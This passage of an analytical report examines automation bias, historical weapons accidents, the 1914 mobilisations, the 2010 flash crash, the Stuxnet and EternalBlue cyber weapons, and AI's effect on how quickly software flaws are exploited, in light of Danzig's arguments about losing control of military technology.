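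The pilots had a little over four minutes, far longer than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, but extra time helps little when people have lost track of what their machine is doing. Hawley writes that when a machine takes over operators' work, they become slower to notice and respond to trouble, and their skills gradually decline. Simulators help, but extreme situations are the hardest to simulate and the ones people most need to practise. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably.

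### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

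Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed at random to an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

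They changed it 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time when the adviser was an AI. The figure was 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. That fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The description of the adviser had a surprisingly small effect. People were less than two percentage points more likely to switch if the AI was described as extensively tested.

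Switching is not necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often correct. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right with no time limit, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to defer to a machine than of the harm from doing so.

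A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time.

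The paper describes those figures as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Everyone had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the public's easier rounds and 520 of the cadets' would have included advice. The paper counts 1,592 and 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45 per cent reported for such rejections is much too high.

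The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent would also understate how often people follow wrong advice, because the machine was right in many of those rounds. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, views of AI and practice scores, which were 77 per cent for the cadets and 52 per cent for the public. The cadets' advantage therefore looks real, but its cause is uncertain, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets responded sensibly to the adviser's description, switching almost twice as often when it was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public.

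None of the participants had lives at stake, and none had spent months watching a machine get things right. The lack of that experience probably makes the results too optimistic, because people tend to stop checking a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

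Supervisors also have less to contribute as machines improve. Suppose a supervisor catches half of a machine's mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the machine makes 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, the supervisor corrects 10 and introduces about 4 new ones. If it makes only 2 mistakes, the supervisor corrects 1 and still introduces about 4. These numbers are invented, and some mistakes are worse than others, but this is one way Danzig could be right that the benefit of human supervision is declining, even if people get no worse at it.

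### What Petrov had

The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) says that ground radars should have detected the missiles as they came over the horizon, but found nothing. Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. He trusted his instinct and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

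Petrov was in a much better position than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. He had a second source of information that did not depend on the satellites, and nothing would launch automatically if he hesitated. A programmer could have written a rule requiring the satellites and the radars to agree, and a machine following it would have reached the same answer. Unlike such a machine, Petrov had the advantage of being able to doubt the system even if nobody had foreseen that particular fault. But he was close to guessing, and another officer might have guessed differently.

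People sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding puts more of the blame on the people who designed the system years earlier with too little input from sailors. Both explanations can be true, since a frightened crew may fail to use correct information that is hard to read.

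Better training and design can help people supervise automated weapons. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley says these changes helped but did not go far enough. In 2017 training was still too short, operators still moved on before they became proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He recommends giving crews difficult cases to practise on and letting them learn from experience when to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues also cite research that supports designs that make people verify a machine's output independently, and indicates that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

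Danzig's claim that human supervision brings "little" benefit is therefore too sweeping. A supervisor with practice, time and an independent source of information can be worth having, and some settings provide all three. But meeting these conditions slows the response, and speed is often the reason for automating a weapon. Hawley himself thinks that against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, close human control could overwhelm the operators and let missiles through.

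The pressure for speed has grown. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System uses AI to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about twenty people in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand people during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Fewer people therefore have less time to notice a mistake, though this does not prove that commanders made more of them.

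### Accidents since the report

The closest recent parallel to the Patriot cases is the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*'s firing on two US Navy F/A-18s on 22 December 2024. Its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. Two aviators ejected before a missile hit their jet, and another missile narrowly missed the second aircraft. The ship's identification equipment was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that shared aircraft positions had also been failing. The Navy found the identification fault in other ships' Aegis systems and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown.

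Investigators still concluded that the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available. They also found that the captain had lost track of the situation, that the crew could not help, and that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. As in Kuwait two decades earlier, a crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile while relying on identification equipment that had failed without their knowledge.

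The Navy has also had trouble with boats that steer themselves. Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that one stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software that controlled them. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

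The public record of accidents with military AI is thin. The Patriot and Aegis cases involve older automation, and the drone-boat accidents caused no reported deaths. The lack of cases may partly reflect good luck or careful use, but militaries also reveal little. Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and the public learned of the drone-boat collision from videos that Reuters obtained. Published investigations may also attribute a death to operator error when software contributed to it. Ding cites the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

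American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited it as current policy in May 2026. It requires weapons designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so much depends on what officials consider appropriate. It also asks for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Patriots had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "on the loop" supervision collapses under realistic conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute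 to decide and no source of information independent of the weapon. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require an independent source.

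## Interacting systems: the mobilisations of 1914 and the 2010 flash crash

Most of the accidents described so far involved a fault, such as a badly placed lanyard or identification equipment without power, but emergent effects can occur without one. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a book on fly genetics. The first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software charged about 1.27 times the first's price, perhaps because the second seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each time both programs updated, the price rose by about 27 per cent, and it passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

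Both programs did what their owners wanted, but the price kept growing because the two numbers multiplied together came to more than 1, rather than less than 1, which would have made it shrink. Neither seller could have discovered the problem by testing its own software alone. Rival armed forces are in a worse position than the booksellers because they deliberately hide their rules from each other.

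Danzig's own example is the start of the First World War. According to Breaking Defense, the armies of 1914 combined railways, telegraphs, mass mobilisation and quick-firing guns on a scale nobody had tried before, and the people in charge did not fully understand the result.

### Why moving first seemed to pay

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum it could hardly accept. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. To fight a major war, each of these powers first had to mobilise, which meant calling up its reservists and taking them to the frontier by train.

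The historian Francis Gavin explains in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. It planned to send most of its army against France, win quickly, and then move the troops east by rail. Until then, a small German force and the Austrians would hold off the Russians. This could work only if Russia was slow to mobilise, so each day that Russia prepared without a German response left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan was an open secret, which gave France and Russia a reason to start early too. Once one country had put its army on trains, its neighbours had to do the same or risk defeat.

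German planners also worried that Russia would wipe out Germany's lead in mobilisation speed by building more and better railways. If war was coming anyway, they had a reason to prefer it in 1914 rather than later.

Some of the advantage of attacking first was imaginary. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had helped defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win short, decisive wars. But Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting.

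Moltke still wanted to mobilise, and on 29 July he pressed the German chancellor to do so in a memorandum reprinted as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. He accepted that this would probably bring in France. Russia ordered a general mobilisation on 30 July. Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the German order on 1 August, which made 2 August the first day of mobilisation (*The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization*, German History in Documents and Images).

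### "It cannot be done"

Then a telegram came from the German ambassador in London. According to Chicago Boyz (2018), a history and politics blog, the ambassador thought the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering British neutrality, and a guarantee of French neutrality, if Germany attacked only Russia. The Kaiser was delighted, called Moltke back and told him to march the whole army east. In HistoryNet's version, Moltke replied that this was impossible because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". According to Weapons and Warfare, the Kaiser telegraphed King George V that he could not cancel the mobilisation for "technical reasons", but would use his troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed that France would stay neutral.

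But Grey had made no such offer. The ambassador had misread some vague remarks, London corrected the mistake that night, and the Kaiser let Moltke carry on in the west. Even with perfectly flexible railways, Germany would have had to fight on two fronts, because France had not agreed to stay out. The exchange shows how rigid the German plan was, but it is poor evidence that the rigidity caused the war.

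Moltke may also have been wrong about the trains. General Hermann von Staabs, who had run the general staff's railway department before the war, published a book in 1925 with tables and charts showing how Germany could have moved four armies from the west to fight Russia. Staabs was defending his old department's reputation, and nobody ever tried his timetable. His four armies were also only part of the force, whereas the Kaiser had asked for the whole army. If Staabs was right, the railways could have handled a large change, but Moltke was describing an army that had no current plan for one. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern war in 1913. This supports Danzig's emphasis on design, because the Kaiser lost the option when his staff dropped that plan, more than a year before he asked for it.

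### War by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest claim for the railways' role in *War by Timetable* (1969). According to Ham's summary in *War by train timetable*, Taylor thought the timetables "imposed" war on statesmen who could not stop the trains. Barbara Tuchman had written something similar in *The Guns of August*, where military schedules drag heads of state forward as they try to back away. Ham himself makes the milder claim that stopping the trains was technically possible but difficult, because one country's departures would set off its enemy's.

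Marc Trachtenberg disputes the stronger version in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), arguing that the leaders knew what they were risking. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on preparations that would let it mobilise faster later. It tried to keep them secret, which it would have had no reason to do if it had thought them harmless. German generals found out, and Trachtenberg thinks this is mainly why they demanded action.

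Trachtenberg also doubts that diplomacy was heading for a settlement before military measures interrupted it. For most of the crisis, governments paid little attention to the terms of a settlement. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought the Russians were bluffing. After he learned on 29 July that they had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, he telegraphed Vienna at three in the morning to demand that it negotiate. So the military steps that made war more likely also prompted Germany's first serious attempt to avoid it. Trachtenberg still accepts much of the older argument, including, for the most part, the claim that Russia's general mobilisation cut off talks that could have succeeded.

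Two of his critics give the timetables even less weight. Dale Copeland argues that Germany wanted a continental war before Russia became too strong, and that the exact order of the mobilisations is therefore a distraction. Stephen Schuker agrees that Germany was looking for an excuse to strike first. If they are right, the war resulted more from a decision than from an accident, which makes it a poor example for Danzig's argument.

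The historians are unlikely to settle this, but leaders do not seem to have been helpless on any of these accounts. Gavin notes that the same powers had come through crises in 1905–06, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war, and they had railways and war plans then too.

The plans did make brinkmanship more dangerous. A government that wanted to threaten its rival, or only to protect itself, had to take steps that looked like the start of an attack, and the rival lost ground if it waited to find out whether an attack was coming. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, compares such moments to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He says that a perceptive student sometimes asks who put the players in that situation. In 1914 the staff officers who had written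 the plans were partly responsible.

Breaking Defense argues that cyber weapons create the same pressure. They often depend on a particular flaw in the enemy's software, so an attacker who sees the enemy starting to repair such flaws has to use the weapon or lose it. Gavin is more cautious about the comparison. Cyberattacks can shorten the time for decisions, as railways did, but their effects may be temporary or reversible, and they cannot occupy a country.

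### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges keep far better records than foreign ministries, so investigators could follow the flash crash of 6 May 2010 second by second. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), studied the crash jointly. Their staffs released the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

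The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Only 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded it that day belonged to high-frequency firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, but those few accounts made up a large part of the volume. Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. The regulators give this sequence, in New York time:

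- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency firms and other traders buy many of the contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The high-frequency firms start selling what they have bought. This adds to the trading volume, so the fund's program sells faster. The E-mini falls about 3 per cent.
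- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price falls another 1.7 per cent.
- **2:45:28.** The exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds. The price begins to recover soon afterwards.
- **2:45 to 3:00.** Many firms' systems stop trading individual shares while people check whether the prices are real. With so few buyers left, some shares in large companies sell for a cent.
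- **About 3:00.** Most prices are back to normal.

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. This is usually reasonable, but on 6 May much of the volume came from the same few firms passing contracts back and forth. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 9 per cent at its lowest and closed down about 3 per cent. SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, reports in *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) that around $1 trillion of market value disappeared at one point, and that 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

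Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency firms traded on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that these firms had not caused the crash. But the firms' usual quick selling made the fall worse when they did it at the same time.

Two weeks after the crash, the chairman of the company that runs the futures exchange told the Senate that its staff had found no evidence of improper trading (Duffy, 2010). In 2016, however, Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in an American court to manipulating the E-mini with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Prosecutors said that he had contributed to the crash, though experts disagree about how much. His orders make 6 May a less pure example of an emergent effect, but a few false orders could not have done so much damage without the other programs' reactions.

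### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The one triggered at 2:45:28 detects chain reactions among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not complete any trades. This gave buyers time to come forward before the next sale. When trading resumed, the E-mini stood at 1,056.75, and it reached 1,097 within three minutes.

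CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. CME Group runs the exchange and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded on other exchanges and kept collapsing for several minutes. A separate circuit breaker for the whole stock market required a fall of at least 10 per cent, so it did not trigger.

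Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on limits for individual shares. The new rule paused trading in a share that moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Such pauses, called circuit breakers, can also cause problems. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. Investors who feared that trading was about to stop had rushed to sell first, much as the generals of 1914 had rushed to mobilise first.

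### Why rivals have no referee

Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to one another faster than people can follow. No such war has happened, and the flash crash shows only that automated systems can interact this way in a market. But the article is right that battlefields lack circuit breakers.

An exchange can stop every trader at once because all their orders go through its computers and they agreed to its rules. It can detect trouble by watching prices. It can also undo some of the damage, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled the trades that were furthest from normal prices. Even a company whose AI agents interact badly has authority over all of them. Nobody has that authority over two hostile armies, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The two sides also have no agreed measure of when a battle has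 gone wrong, since a sudden collapse on one side may be what the other intended.

A military can limit its own weapons, for example by making them hold fire after a set number of shots until an officer has checked the target. That would slow an accidental exchange even if the enemy did nothing similar. But an enemy that discovered the limit could plan an attack around it, which gives commanders a reason to set the limit high or switch it off in a crisis.

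A mutual pause is also difficult because each side has to believe that the other has stopped. Grey, who offered to mediate, was the nearest thing to a referee in 1914. On 31 July he was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out of the war if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but by then Russia's general mobilisation was under way. On 30 July, according to Trachtenberg, France had urged Russia to announce that it was slowing its military preparations but to continue them.

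## Cyber weapons that escaped or were stolen

A cyber weapon leaves its code on the victim's computers, where anyone who finds it can study and copy it, whereas a missile destroys itself when it hits its target. Cyber weapons should therefore readily support Danzig's claim that proliferation closely follows innovation. Two weapons attributed to the United States became public in the 2010s. Stuxnet spread far beyond the Iranian plant that its makers wanted to sabotage, and EternalBlue leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency.

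### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which are tall, fragile cylinders that spin at very high speed. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had developed the worm. David Sanger, who wrote the story, said in a Michigan Public interview, *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012), that the Americans had built a replica of the plant and wrecked a centrifuge there using only computer commands.

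Stuxnet's makers seem to have wanted to wear out Iran's centrifuges and make the engineers doubt their own competence, rather than wreck everything at once. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, concludes this in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a paper in which he thanks Danzig for comments. An official told Sanger much the same. Langner points out that Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying all the working machines would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years he thinks Stuxnet achieved.

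Stuxnet's effectiveness is uncertain. Sanger reported that one version of the worm disabled 1,000 centrifuges and that American officials estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, but some outside experts told him that Iran had recovered fairly quickly. The head of Iran's nuclear agency acknowledged in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Outsiders do not know how many of the plant's controllers the worm infected, and Langner accepts that the problems inspectors saw in 2009 could have had another cause.

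A security company in Belarus reported the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*. Roughly 60 per cent of them were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 other countries.

Sanger and Langner disagree about how Stuxnet got out. Sanger says a programming error let the worm jump to an engineer's computer at Natanz, and from there it reached the internet. Langner says this is technically impossible, because the code on an infected controller lacked the part that spreads the worm. He thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried it on their laptops to other clients, whose own contractors and remote connections spread it further. Symantec's evidence supports Langner's account. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten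 initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. It concluded that the worm had left those organisations through their work with partners.

If Langner is right, Stuxnet's escape was hardly an accident. The worm sent its makers the names and addresses of the computers it infected, so they must have expected it to spread, and he thinks they accepted this. But they lost the ability to stop it, because they could not remove the sabotage code from an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran cut the worm's connection to the servers they had used to direct it.

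Danzig nevertheless cites Stuxnet's built-in expiry date as a model. He told Breaking Defense that designers could build similar off switches into AI. The later versions of Stuxnet stopped infecting new machines on 24 June 2012. An earlier version had expired on 4 July 2009, 12 days after the makers finished its successor.

The expiry date was a sensible precaution, but it fell two years after the worm's discovery and did not disable code already on a controller. The worm's narrow targeting probably prevented more harm than the expiry date did. The sabotage worked only on machinery arranged like that at Natanz, so on most of the 100,000 infected computers the worm was a nuisance that somebody had to remove. An off switch is also a poor defence against theft, since a thief who understands the code can remove the switch.

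Langner was more worried about what others would learn from Stuxnet. He counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes in 2013 and expected all the serious ones to copy its methods. An imitator could copy them at much lower cost. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, which an attacker who wanted publicity would not need to do. Natanz was unique, but power stations and chemical plants in many countries use equipment from the same few suppliers.

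But he could not explain why no enemy of the United States had tried it yet. Imitation was slow, even though anyone could download Stuxnet's code. Hackers first cut off part of Ukraine's electricity in December 2015, five and a half years after Stuxnet was discovered. American prosecutors later blamed the military intelligence service of Russia, one of the most capable states in cyber warfare.

### EternalBlue

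In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly belonged to the NSA. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) reports that they included 15 exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of particular software flaws. The group also had EternalBlue, which it had not yet published. This was an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and the NSA had reportedly been using it for more than five years. When the agency learned of the theft, it privately told Microsoft about the flaw.

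| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch, a correction for the flaw | 31 before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 28 after |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 74 after |

The leak came on Good Friday. Fortune (2017) reported that security experts thought it was an emergency for Microsoft. Late that night, the company said it had already patched the flaws. The March patch protected computers from EternalBlue, but a great many owners had not installed it.

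WannaCry scrambled computers' files and demanded a ransom. It disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in hospitals, schools, businesses and homes in over 150 countries, and paying did not unlock them, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). The American government blamed North Korea. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, put the cost at "billions" of dollars, as reported in Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the attack within hours; the NSA did not. He had come across a "kill-switch" in the code by chance, according to IELR Blog (2017).

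NotPetya did more damage. It began in Ukraine and spread to more than 60 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, which had cost just three of the victims nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports estimates of NotPetya's worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue, so the NSA's leak does not account for all of that cost. If Russia meant NotPetya to hurt only Ukraine, then it also lost control of its weapon.

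After the theft, the NSA could still warn Microsoft, and its warning gave everyone 59 days to prepare for WannaCry. The agency could also have told the public how serious the flaw was, but it did not, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. A public warning would have come close to admitting what the agency had lost, but it might have persuaded more hospitals to install the patch. The NSA could not delete the stolen copies or update other people's computers.

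Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, as quoted in Fortune (2017). Smith had an interest in directing attention to the NSA, since the flaw was in Microsoft's product. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a thief can fire a stolen missile only once, while any number of people can use a leaked exploit at the same time. It also overstates the danger, since a software manufacturer can send out an update that protects computers from the exploit.

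Danzig draws a political lesson from these thefts. *When is a "Search" minus the Quantum Theory, for Law Professors* (2018), a page from a computer security blog, quotes him on keeping risks secret. He argues that secrecy leaves a programme with few supporters outside government, and that the intelligence agencies should have learned this when hackers stole their tools and the public did not defend the agencies. The blogger admires Danzig but rejects his remedy, arguing that nobody can leave a technological race by slowing down. However, Danzig's main proposals concern design and contingency planning, which a country can do while racing.

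### Why late security costs more

The flaw behind EternalBlue was in every version of Windows that Microsoft then supported. A programmer could have corrected it once before release, but by 2017 Microsoft had to patch each version separately and millions of owners had to install the patch. Installing it can require a hospital to take a scanner out of service and check that it still works afterwards. Many organisations delayed installation, and some were running versions so old that Microsoft had stopped issuing free updates for them.

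Machinery is even harder to patch. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, gives the example of Fiat Chrysler, which recalled more than a million vehicles after hackers took remote control of a Jeep and drove it into a ditch. The supplier of the control software at Natanz took two years to patch one of the weaknesses that Stuxnet had used. Langner says others still had no patch in 2013, and that the worst were deliberate features that engineers found useful. Removing them would have meant redesigning the product and everything its customers had built around it.

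Danzig advises thinking about loss of control when designing a technology, because at that stage the designer only has to change one thing. Once a society depends on the technology, thousands of organisations have to change at once while they continue to work, and each has a reason to wait.

Danzig's own earlier work suggests that building in security early also has drawbacks. In slides for a 2015 talk, he traced digital insecurity to the qualities that make computers useful, such as their flexibility, their ability to communicate and the concentration of data in one place. Removing the risk therefore means giving up some of the benefit. He recommended leaner systems, with people and non-digital equipment at critical points, and suggested that the government build one Navy ship with fewer vulnerabilities to find out what works.

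Schneider, a former Air Force officer, shows why commanders accept the risk. The makers of a digital upgrade for the SA-3, an old Soviet anti-aircraft missile, advertise a 72 to 99 per cent chance of destroying the target, compared with 50 per cent for the original. But the upgrade also connects the radar to networks that an enemy can attack, and crews who train only on the automated version may not be able to tell when someone is deceiving it. Schneider thinks the most stable arrangement is a military that uses digital systems but can still fight without them. Keeping that ability takes money and training every year, even though it isn't needed in most years.

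### Why some technologies spread slowly

Cyber weapons also lose their effectiveness quickly. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft, and the company patched one of them less than seven weeks after the worm was discovered. War on the Rocks recalls ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes rivers so that soldiers can cross them and could then freeze the oceans. WannaCry, by contrast, was over in days, and a patch that stopped it already existed.

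Other military technologies, such as the centrifuges at Natanz, are difficult to copy even with the plans in hand. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole the centrifuge design, a European one from around 1970, and his network supplied Iran with machines. Iran was experimenting with them by 1987. According to Langner, Iran then took more than ten years to do what Pakistan had done in two, despite plenty of oil money and newer control technology, and its centrifuges still worked at best half as well as they should have. Iran had blueprints and sample machines but lacked people with the experience to run them.

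Political scientists have found the same pattern elsewhere. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new weapon spreads slowly if it is expensive or forces a military to reorganise. This is why few countries operate large aircraft carriers a century after their invention. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that copying has become harder as weapons have become more complex. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all other battleships obsolete, and Germany had its first equivalent in service about three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's answer, the J-20, took until 2017. Gilli and Gilli doubted that the J-20 was as good, even though Chinese spies had stolen a lot of American data.

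How fast a technology spreads therefore depends largely on how much work the copier still has to do. EternalBlue was a finished product, and somebody used it within 28 days of the leak. Others could learn a method from Stuxnet's code, but to use it on a different target they had to learn how that target worked. Copying a stealth fighter takes a whole industry. Danzig's "almost invariably" describes leaked software well but is too strong for all these cases together. Officials using IARPA's checklist for new programmes must first estimate how long a rival would need, and these cases suggest anything from a month to decades.

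### AI and the time left to respond

AI reduces the work left for someone copying a cyber weapon. A skilled reader can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so its release starts a race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and owners who have to install the patch. The security firm Mandiant found that in 2018 and 2019 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch, so WannaCry's 59 days was typical of the period. By 2023 the average was five days. AI can't be the main cause of that fall, since most of it happened before AI models could do this kind of work reliably.

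AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. One flaw it found, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave major software companies access to the model first so that they could make repairs.

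Anthropic's decision resembles the NSA's warning to Microsoft, except that it came before anyone had stolen anything. It also has the same weakness, because fixes must be installed to work. AI helps defenders find and fix flaws as much as it helps attackers exploit them, but in 2017 the fix already existed and the delay was in installing it. A hospital that took two months to update its machines was unlucky to be hit then, but if attackers now need only days to exploit a flaw, such a hospital will be exposed almost every time. Danzig's 2025 paper urging the Pentagon to adopt AI faster was largely about this race between attackers and defenders.

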